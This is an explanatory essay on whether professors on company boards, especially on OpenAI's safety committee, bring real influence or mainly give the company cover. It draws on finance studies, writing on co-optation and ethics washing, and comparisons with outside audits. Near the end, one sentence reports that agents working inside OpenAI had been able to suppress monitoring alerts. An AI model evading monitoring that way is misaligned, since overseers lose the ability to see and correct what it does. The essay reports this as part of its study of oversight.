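OpenAI has published more about how Christiano's other job limits him. The OpenAI Foundation announced in a footnote that his recusal for his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation covers OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

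The second part matters because OpenAI's competitors also submit models to the centre. Without it, an OpenAI director could help judge an unreleased Anthropic model and learn its capabilities. US criminal law also generally bars federal employees from taking part in particular government matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, so some form of recusal was probably legally required.

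The centre also works on standards, and the footnote leaves unclear whether "OpenAI-related" covers a testing standard that would apply to every frontier developer, including OpenAI. If it does, Christiano can do little of the centre's work on frontier models, but if it doesn't, he could help write rules that OpenAI would have to follow.

The recusal covers only his government role. At OpenAI he can still vote on models that his colleagues at the centre have tested, and he could not do the job the foundation appointed him to do otherwise. Carnegie Mellon could not simply copy this arrangement for Kolter, because a professor of machine learning who recused himself from everything related to OpenAI would have to give up much of his teaching and research.

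## Do professors on boards change how companies behave?

Finance researchers have tried to measure whether professors make good directors in ordinary companies. American companies with professors on their boards perform somewhat better than those without, and Chinese share prices fell when a government rule drove academics off boards. It is much harder to show that the professors caused the difference.

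### Professors on American boards

*Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance* (Francis, Hasan and Wu, 2015) is the main American study. It covers the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small listed companies. In an earlier version, Francis and colleagues reported that about 40% of these companies had an academic director between 1998 and 2011. The asset manager Alpha Architect (2014), in a summary with the same title, put the sample at 10,456 observations and 1,391 academic directors.

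The study found that companies with academic directors had a 3% higher return on assets (profit as a share of assets) and a 3.5% higher Tobin's Q, according to *Corporate Law Professors on Public Company Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), a review by the law professor Lawrence Cunningham. Tobin's Q is roughly a company's market value divided by its book value, so it rises when investors expect the company to use its assets well.

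Francis and his co-authors think professors help by advising and monitoring managers. Academic directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees. Their companies paid chief executives less in cash and more in shares, and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results. They also made better acquisitions and had lower discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. These findings fit the explanation, but each again compares companies that have professors with companies that don't.

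### The selection problem

Suppose there are 200 companies. Half are well run and earn 8% on their assets, and half are badly run and earn 4%. Seventy-five of the well-run companies have a professor on the board, but only 25 of the badly run ones do, and the professors have no effect on earnings. Companies with a professor will still earn 7% on average, and companies without one will earn 5%. Anyone who compared only these averages could wrongly conclude that professors raise earnings by two percentage points, when the difference exists because well-run companies are more likely to have a professor on the board.

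Zhu (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *Two Essays on Corporate Governance*, found that American companies with academic directors were larger, older and less indebted than others, and spent more on research. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size or debt, but good management is hard to measure. The comparison therefore can't fully support the headline of Marginal Revolution's *Academics on Corporate Boards Increase Profits* (2013), a blog post about an early version of the Francis study.

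The professors who get board seats are unusual too. Cunningham interviewed a dozen law professors with board experience, and almost all said they had been chosen for reasons other than being professors, such as having been a dean or a securities regulator. If their companies did well, that other experience might explain why.

Researchers can avoid comparing good companies with bad ones by measuring how a company's share price reacts when it announces a new director. *Appointments of academic directors* (White, Woidtke and colleagues, 2014) measured this reaction for more than 400 companies that appointed academics over 12 years. The reaction depended heavily on the kind of academic. But most of these companies were small or medium-sized and were expanding their boards, so investors may have been responding partly to the company's wider plans. Reactions to ordinary resignations are similarly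 hard to interpret, because directors often leave companies that are already in trouble.

### China's forced resignations

Professors' effect on companies is easier to measure when they leave boards for reasons unrelated to how each company is doing, and a Chinese regulation came close to creating those conditions. In October 2013 the Communist Party's Rule 18 barred government officials above a certain rank from company boards as part of an anti-corruption campaign. On 3 November 2015 the Ministry of Education's Regulation 11 extended the ban to university employees. It was aimed mainly at senior administrators, but its scope was unclear and other academics left as well. Academic resignations from the boards of listed companies rose from 11 in October 2015 to 197 in December.

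Chen, Garel and Tourani-Rad (2019), in *The value of academics*, studied 324 of these resignations over six months, leaving out those that companies attributed to health or family. Share prices fell an average of 0.77% in the three days around each resignation, after adjusting for the wider market. Before the rule, academic resignations had no clear effect on share prices. The researchers also matched 78 of the academics with non-academic directors of similar age and experience who left companies in the same industry in the same month. Share prices fell 0.68 percentage points more when the academics left.

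When the ministry issued the rule, shares in companies with academic directors fell by 1.72%, but shares in companies without any fell by 1.51%. Only the difference of 0.21 percentage points, or 0.46 points between similar companies, could reflect the loss of academics.

Chen and colleagues think investors valued academics mostly for keeping managers in check. Share prices fell by 1.18% when an academic resigned from a board chaired by the chief executive, compared with 0.30% at other companies. They fell by 1.38% when the academic had no job outside their university, and by 0.45% when the academic had one. Companies also struggled to find substitutes. They replaced 22% of the academics who resigned before the rule with other academics, but only 8% of those who resigned afterwards.

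Because the rule applied whether a company was doing well or badly, it removes much of the selection problem. Some doubt remains about what investors thought they were losing, because academics can bring political connections as well as oversight. Share prices fell by 2.21% when the departing academic held a national or provincial leadership post. There were only 22 such cases, but they suggest that connections mattered. However, Fan (2016), in *The Value of Political Connections in China*, found no immediate effect on share prices when the 2013 rule removed officials, and neither did Chen's team.

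The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the academics who resigned were administrators. In its text, 74% of those who left after the rule held no administrative post, but in its breakdown of share-price reactions, 239 of the 324 (also 74%) held one. This may not change the main result, since prices fell by similar amounts in both groups. But if the breakdown is right, the study is largely about university administrators.

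The paper's evidence on profits is weaker than its evidence on share prices. Over the two years after the rule, return on assets fell by about one percentage point at companies that had academic directors, relative to companies that had none. But the 324 resignations came from only 257 of the 1,381 companies with academic directors. To account for the whole difference, return on assets at those 257 companies would have had to fall by more than five percentage points on average, when the typical company in the study earned about 3%. Later resignations may explain some of the gap, but other differences between the two groups probably contributed too.

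Even a reliable fall in share price would not prove that a company's conduct got worse. *Value of Politically Connected Independent Directors*, a study of the 2013 rule, argues that companies were better governed after losing such directors. Boards monitored managers more effectively, controlling shareholders took less for themselves, and spending on travel and entertainment fell. A well-connected professor could therefore make money for shareholders by obtaining favours for the company, even if he weakens its board.

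### Innovation

Zhu examined 2,120 American companies from 2000 to 2017 and defined an academic director as an independent director with a doctorate and a mainly academic career. Companies with at least one produced 20.2% more patents than those without, and other inventors cited their patents more often. Directors who had doctorates but worked in industry made no clear difference, so the degree alone does not seem to matter.

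To deal with selection, Zhu studied companies whose directors had died. Death, like China's rule, removes directors for reasons usually unrelated to the company's performance. Companies that lost an academic director this way later had 30.7% fewer citation-weighted patent applications than companies in the same industry that lost a non-academic director in the same year. Total citations fell by 77.7%. The direction of the result is more believable than the size of this drop, which is implausibly large for one part-time director and may be due largely to a few companies with heavily cited patents.

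More innovation did not always make companies more valuable. Academic directors were associated with a 5% higher Tobin's Q at companies that spent heavily on research, but with no clear difference at those that spent little.

### Honest accounts and social responsibility

The findings on accounting come closest to the work of a safety committee, which also has to notice when managers' reports are misleading. Francis and colleagues found less room for manipulation in the accounts of companies with academic directors. But there was fraud at Kangmei, a Chinese drug company where four of the five independent directors were university professors, according to Shine's *High liability vs low benefit*. Kangmei admitted in 2019 that it had used false documents to overstate its cash by $4.3 billion, Fortune (2021) reported.

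A court held each of the five liable for 5% to 10% of investors' compensation, or 123 million to 246 million yuan, though Kangmei had paid them about 10,000 yuan a month. More than 30 independent directors of other companies resigned within weeks. One scandal doesn't disprove a finding about the average company, but it shows that outside professors can miss a fraud, or fail to stop it, when managers control the records directors are shown.

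Professors may also encourage companies to be more open. *The Value of Academic Directors to Stakeholders* is a study of Taiwan, where the law lists university teaching among the qualifications for independent directors and academics make up 40% of them. Companies with academic directors were more likely to publish a separate social responsibility report when the law did not require one, and to have an outside party check it. The link also held for academics who knew the company's industry, but evidence that accounting expertise helped was limited. Publishing a report is easier than changing what a company does, though an outside check makes exaggeration harder.

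Cho and colleagues (2017) found that companies with professors on their boards had higher ratings for donations, employee benefits and diversity, according to *Impact of professor‐directors on Chinese firms' environmental performance*. ESSEC Knowledge, a publication of one researcher's business school, attributes this to professors' higher standards of professional ethics. Another possible explanation is that rich companies can more easily afford generous benefits and attract well-known professors.

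### Scientists, business professors and administrators

White and colleagues found that investors welcomed professors of science, medicine and engineering, whom companies seemed to appoint for their expertise. Similarly, Zhu found that the link with patents held for directors from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but not for those from business, law or other fields. In China, share prices did not fall significantly further when the resigning director was an engineer, but the sample included only 14 engineers.

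The evidence on business professors is more mixed. White's team found that investors reacted little when companies appointed business or law professors. Yet the early version of the Francis study found that academics with business-related degrees had the strongest link with company performance. Both could be right, since an appointment may not surprise investors even if the director later proves useful. *Business Professors in the Boardroom* (2021) found that business professors in China protected small shareholders better against managers and controlling owners, but that their companies invested less efficiently. The study attributes this to the professors' high ethical standards and lack of industry experience. On a safety committee, the better oversight might justify some loss of efficiency.

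Administrators such as presidents and deans made up 60% of the appointments White's team studied, and companies seemed to want them mainly for their contacts. Investors reacted well to administrators from business schools and badly to those who worked far from the company. Francis and colleagues found that professors without administrative jobs accounted for the link between academic directors and better company performance. One plausible reason is that a university president has less time to read board papers than an ordinary professor does.

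### What carries over to AI companies

Most of these studies measure a director's performance by profits or share price, but a director responsible for AI safety may have to reduce both. If Zico Kolter's committee delayed a profitable model for three months because its safeguards were weak, the delay would count against him in a study based on return on assets. Investors might even sell a listed AI company's shares after hearing that a strict safety researcher had joined its board, because they would expect her to use her powers.

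The findings about diligence probably apply best to AI companies, whose safety committees need members who attend meetings, ask for evidence and are willing to oppose a chief executive. The findings about scientists are less reassuring, because in Zhu's study companies with academic directors were more likely to dismiss chief executives who failed to innovate. At an AI company, a scientist with the same enthusiasm for research might speed up work that a safety committee sometimes has to slow down. Her knowledge would help only if she also had a clear duty to put safety first, as members of OpenAI's committee do.

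A study of AI companies would need different measures, such as how often a committee delayed a model, what the company fixed in the meantime, and how many serious accidents followed. It would also face the selection problem, because a company that already takes safety seriously is more likely to recruit a safety researcher. There are also far too few cases for statistics, since OpenAI and Anthropic have two working professors in safety seats between them, compared with the 324 resignations Chen's team studied. Researchers would have to examine individual decisions, such as the two delays Kolter described in court, and find out what managers would have done if nobody had objected.

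## Do these seats give academics influence or give companies cover?

A professor on a safety committee may persuade a company to delay a dangerous model. Her name may also reassure people who would otherwise have demanded stricter controls. The same appointment can have both effects, though supporters of these seats emphasise her chance to change decisions and critics emphasise the benefit to the company's reputation.

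### Co-optation and ethics washing

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the American South. He defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

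The authority needed local allies, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' lobby. One of its three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee. By Selznick's account, the colleges steered the programme towards better-off farmers and helped turn the authority against public ownership of the land around its reservoirs. He called this informal co-optation, in which an organisation gives up real power to people who could otherwise harm it. In formal co-optation, it shares titles and seats but keeps control of decisions.

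Co-opted academics can therefore have influence, but the colleges' influence depended on a lobby that Congress listened to. A computer scientist brings no such lobby to OpenAI. In November 2023 the staff and Microsoft had the power to harm the company, and they used it against the researcher directors. Kolter's nearest equivalent to the Farm Bureau is the attorneys general. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions through "extensive negotiations". That pressure made the committee's powers hard to withdraw.

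Ethics washing is a show of concern about ethics that helps a company avoid regulation. Ben Wagner, a technology policy scholar, warned in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, that companies and governments were treating ethics as a softer substitute for law. He proposed several tests of whether a commitment is serious, including independent outside oversight and a clear explanation of how and why the organisation made each decision. OpenAI's committee does fairly well on oversight because none of its members works for the company, but it does badly on explanation.

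Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, served on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, where industry greatly outnumbered ethicists. He helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group softened them into "critical concerns". In a 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay effective regulation. Yet he also thought the group's guidelines were the best available anywhere.

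In 2020, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", or dismissing all ethical work as public relations because companies misuse some of it. Critics who do this lose a way of arguing about what companies should do. Her warning applies to safety committees too, because a company can appoint someone for its own advantage and still get an honest and effective overseer.

### The case for influence

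A director can see a test result before a launch and vote to withhold approval, while an outside critic may learn of the result only months later.

Christiano gave the most urgent reason for taking such a seat. Someone who fears a catastrophe within three years may think a vote now would help more than a better law later. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, but that developers can do a lot on their own by slowing down, sharing evidence about their safeguards and working towards common standards. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

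Kolter has made a more modest case, telling O'Brien that his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about every kind of safety and security problem in widely used AI systems. He does not seem to have directly answered the accusation that the committee gives the company cover. His best evidence against it would be the two delays and the requests for data that held up other launches.

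Someone less qualified might also take the seat if an expert refused it. The restructuring agreements do not require the committee's chair to know anything about AI, so OpenAI could have appointed someone without that knowledge if Kolter had declined. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that Kolter had a suitable background and seemed "a good choice". OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin at his home during Musk's lawsuit, so he had little reason to flatter the company.

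The weakness of this argument is that it could justify accepting almost any seat. It also assumes that other people will say yes. When one expert refuses, the seat goes to someone else, but if most of a small field refused, OpenAI would have to explain why no respected safety researcher would serve. No one can organise a joint refusal alone, so a researcher may reasonably accept a seat even if she thinks such a refusal would do more good.

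The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author worry that overseers can have too much influence. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), their research summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they accept the usual criticism that overseers may do too little. But they argue that overseers who do not answer to investors may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. OpenAI is one of their examples. Their worry makes sense only if the seats can give people real power, as OpenAI's did for a few days in 2023.

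### The case for cover

OpenAI's nonprofit board elects new directors, and no published term of the restructuring agreements gives the attorneys general a say in whom it picks. A company that fills its own seats can choose, from dozens of qualified researchers, one whose objections it expects to tolerate. That person may still object forcefully, but a serious conflict is less likely than if a regulator or a scientific academy had made the choice.

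The company also controls most of what its critic learns. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers a podcast interview in which Helen Toner gave examples beyond the launch of ChatGPT. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which left them unable to tell how well those processes worked. If she is right, the directors' presence may have reassured outsiders about safeguards that the directors could not assess.

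An appointment can also quiet a critic without any threat, because a director's duty of confidentiality covers most of what she learns. Directors sometimes face pressure as well. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's account that a company lawyer tried to pressure her during the crisis with an "intimidation" tactic. She told The Wall Street Journal that the lawyer claimed the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they stayed and the company fell apart. She disagreed, because a nonprofit's directors must put its mission first. A director less sure of her reading of the law might have given in.

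An employee who leaves can be much blunter. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued in The Atlantic for running AI laboratories like nuclear plants. He called OpenAI's culture "broken" and said its reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Since Toner and McCauley left, no director has publicly given a comparable account of how OpenAI works, although directors can ask for much of the same information.

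OpenAI has written weaker rules for itself despite having a safety committee. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European requirements. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. The difference matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. OpenAI may simply have followed ordinary legal advice to keep binding promises narrow, and its older framework remains in force. The public does not know whether Kolter's committee objected.

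*OpenAI Report Card* takes the harshest view. It says that, with almost the same people on both boards, "it was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. On this view, the boards' structure makes the seats ineffective, however good the people in them are.

### Critics who want the seats to work

Not For Private Gain, which Calvin co-wrote, called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but said the nonprofit's most important function is overseeing the business. It described the committee's use of its powers as encouraging, and called for the committee to have its own staff and for OpenAI to publish more about the committee's work. Calvin said in 2025 that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal if the board members take them seriously" or only words on paper, and that he could not yet tell which.

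Toner's experience has not led her to reject such seats either. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that in November 2026, when asked whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she answered "of course". But she added that the world would be in bad shape if its hopes depended on one trustworthy person. That objection applies to relying on a professor as much as on an executive. She wants different structures and a wider range of people involved.

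Other academics have decided not to serve. Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from Google's council because he did not think it was the right forum, and some of the mathematicians OpenAI approached formed an independent group instead. Acquisti gave up little, since Google's council could not veto anything, but someone who turned down Kolter's seat would give up a vote on whether to release a model.

### Audit, government testing and independent research

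An expert can spend the same day a week checking companies from outside. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the computer scientist Deborah Raji and three colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation to learn how outsiders could check AI systems. They argued that AI policy had neglected the role of third parties, but concluded that audits were unlikely to hold companies to account without careful rules about who the auditors are and what they may see.

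Merlin Stein and colleagues went further in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They compared nine auditing systems from other industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They thought a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff for this. A professor who helped such a body could influence several companies, whereas Kolter's vote affects only OpenAI.

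Independent researchers who look for flaws in a company's models risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks companies to protect people who do this work in good faith. It argues that company-run access programmes are not an adequate substitute, partly because companies choose who takes part. The same objection applies to a seat on a company's board.

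None of these papers directly compares the value of outside audits and board seats, but each describes something a director cannot easily provide. Outside auditors can usually publish more than directors can. OpenAI has promised reports from its new embedded assessors, and according to the headings of *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it has set protocols for publication, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Anthropic has announced no cool-off period for its trustees.

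But assessors who work inside a company still depend on its permission and on its employees. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information", which they dispute.

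An auditor also cannot vote against a launch, so a company could receive a critical report and release the model anyway. A committee member can use the report to help decide whether to release the model, so outside testing and a board seat are more useful together than apart. The field is small enough that evaluators and committee members can have ties to each other. The evaluator METR, for example, began as part of the nonprofit that Christiano founded. If METR's reports go to his committee, the members will need to consider that history.

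### What each view predicts

If these seats give academics influence, OpenAI's committee should cause delays that managers would not have chosen, and the company should publish more about its safety decisions than outsiders force it to. If the seats mainly provide cover, the company should publicise the expert's name but not her disagreements, and her requests should rarely require much of it.

Resignations are harder to interpret, because influential and compliant members both have little reason to leave. The appointment of a known critic is just as ambiguous, because a company would appoint one whether it wanted to change or to neutralise its opponents. In the table, "both" marks evidence that fits either view.

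| Evidence | Influence predicts | Cover predicts | Recorded case | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays to releases | Delays managers would not have chosen | Few delays, or cheap ones | Two formal requests, details unknown | Both |
| Training pauses and cancelled launches | Committee presses for them | Managers decide alone | GPT-6.1 Astra held back; committee's part unknown | Both |
| Disclosures about the committee | Regular accounts of decisions | Names, but few decisions | Delays emerged at a trial | Cover, weakly |
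| Dissent on joining | Company accepts a frank warning | Company prefers reassurance | Christiano's statement | Influence, weakly |
| Dissent after an accident | Argument in private | Loyal silence | Kolter's silence on Hugging Face | Both |
| Use of the strongest power | Directors use it and prevail | Directors never use it | 2023 board dismissed Altman, then lost | Neither fully |
| Committee resignations | Rare, as members often prevail | Rare, as members comply | None known over a safety decision | Both |
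| Advisers' resignations | Company changes course | Company carries on | Nine left Axon's board; drone project halted | Influence, by leaving |
| Appointment of critics | A critic with real power | A critic with too few allies | Christiano: committee vote, one of 11 directors | Both |

Christiano's statement is weak evidence of influence because he published it before he could have learned much as a director. If he criticised a particular OpenAI decision next year and kept his seat, that would be stronger evidence. The disclosures are weak evidence of cover because an influential committee may also have good reasons for secrecy.

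It is similarly hard to tell whether the committee influenced OpenAI's disclosures about its accidents. The company reported in October 2026 that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Bonta's lawsuit as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The committee may have pushed for that report, but several authorities were already investigating OpenAI by then, and they could also have prompted it.

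The events at OpenAI in 2023 contradict a simple version of each view. Lawfare notes that the old board included serious critics of rapid AI development, most notably Toner. A board meant only for show would not have voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was reinstated within days, which fits the view that these seats give companies cover.

### Why two delays cannot decide the matter

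Requests for delay may be only weak evidence that a committee has real influence. An influential committee would probably make them, but a weak one might too, since managers lose little by agreeing to a short delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an influential committee has an 80% chance of making at least two formal requests in 20 months, and a committee that provides only cover has a 60% chance. If someone initially thinks the two kinds of committee are equally likely, then learning of at least two requests should raise her probability of real influence from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

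Kolter's testimony fits two possible histories that would change her estimate in opposite directions. In the first, one delay lasted two months and managers had argued against it in writing. If that has a 30% chance of happening under an influential committee and a 3% chance under a weak one, learning of it would raise her probability that the committee is influential from 50% to about 91%. In the second, both delays lasted three days, while staff finished tests that managers had already ordered. If that has a 20% chance under an influential committee and a 60% chance under a weak one, her probability would fall from 50% to 25%.

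How much the two formal requests for delay show also depends on how many launches the committee reviewed. Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years. At that rate, OpenAI would have had about six in the 20 months before Kolter testified. Requests to delay two of six models would suggest a demanding committee. But Robinson may not have handled every launch the committee reviewed, so the total may be much higher, and two requests in, say, 30 reviews would be less impressive.

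Even with the full details, a researcher would need the managers' plans from before the committee intervened to find out what they would have done without it.

### When a seat is more likely to carry influence

An academic has a better chance of influence if someone outside the company can defend her position. When OpenAI's staff and Microsoft opposed Toner and McCauley, nobody with comparable power supported the two directors. But two attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI stripped Kolter's committee of its authority.

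She also needs employees who will tell her about problems. The October dismissals may make employees less willing to speak to Kolter and Christiano, whether or not the three researchers did anything wrong. Balesni said he had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable, so he was the kind of employee a safety committee would want to hear from. The committee could encourage staff to speak up by giving them a confidential way to reach its members and by reviewing any dismissal of a safety researcher who had raised a concern.

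A second specialist on the committee can check the first one's reasoning and make it harder for managers to dismiss an objection as one person's opinion. Kolter gained such a colleague when Christiano joined.

Finally, the academic must be able to afford to leave. A tenured professor with no shares in the company loses little money by resigning, while someone who hopes for an executive job there may lose a great deal. Managers are more likely to take an academic's objections seriously if they know she can resign and may explain why publicly. Before she accepts the seat, she should decide privately which broken promise would make her resign.
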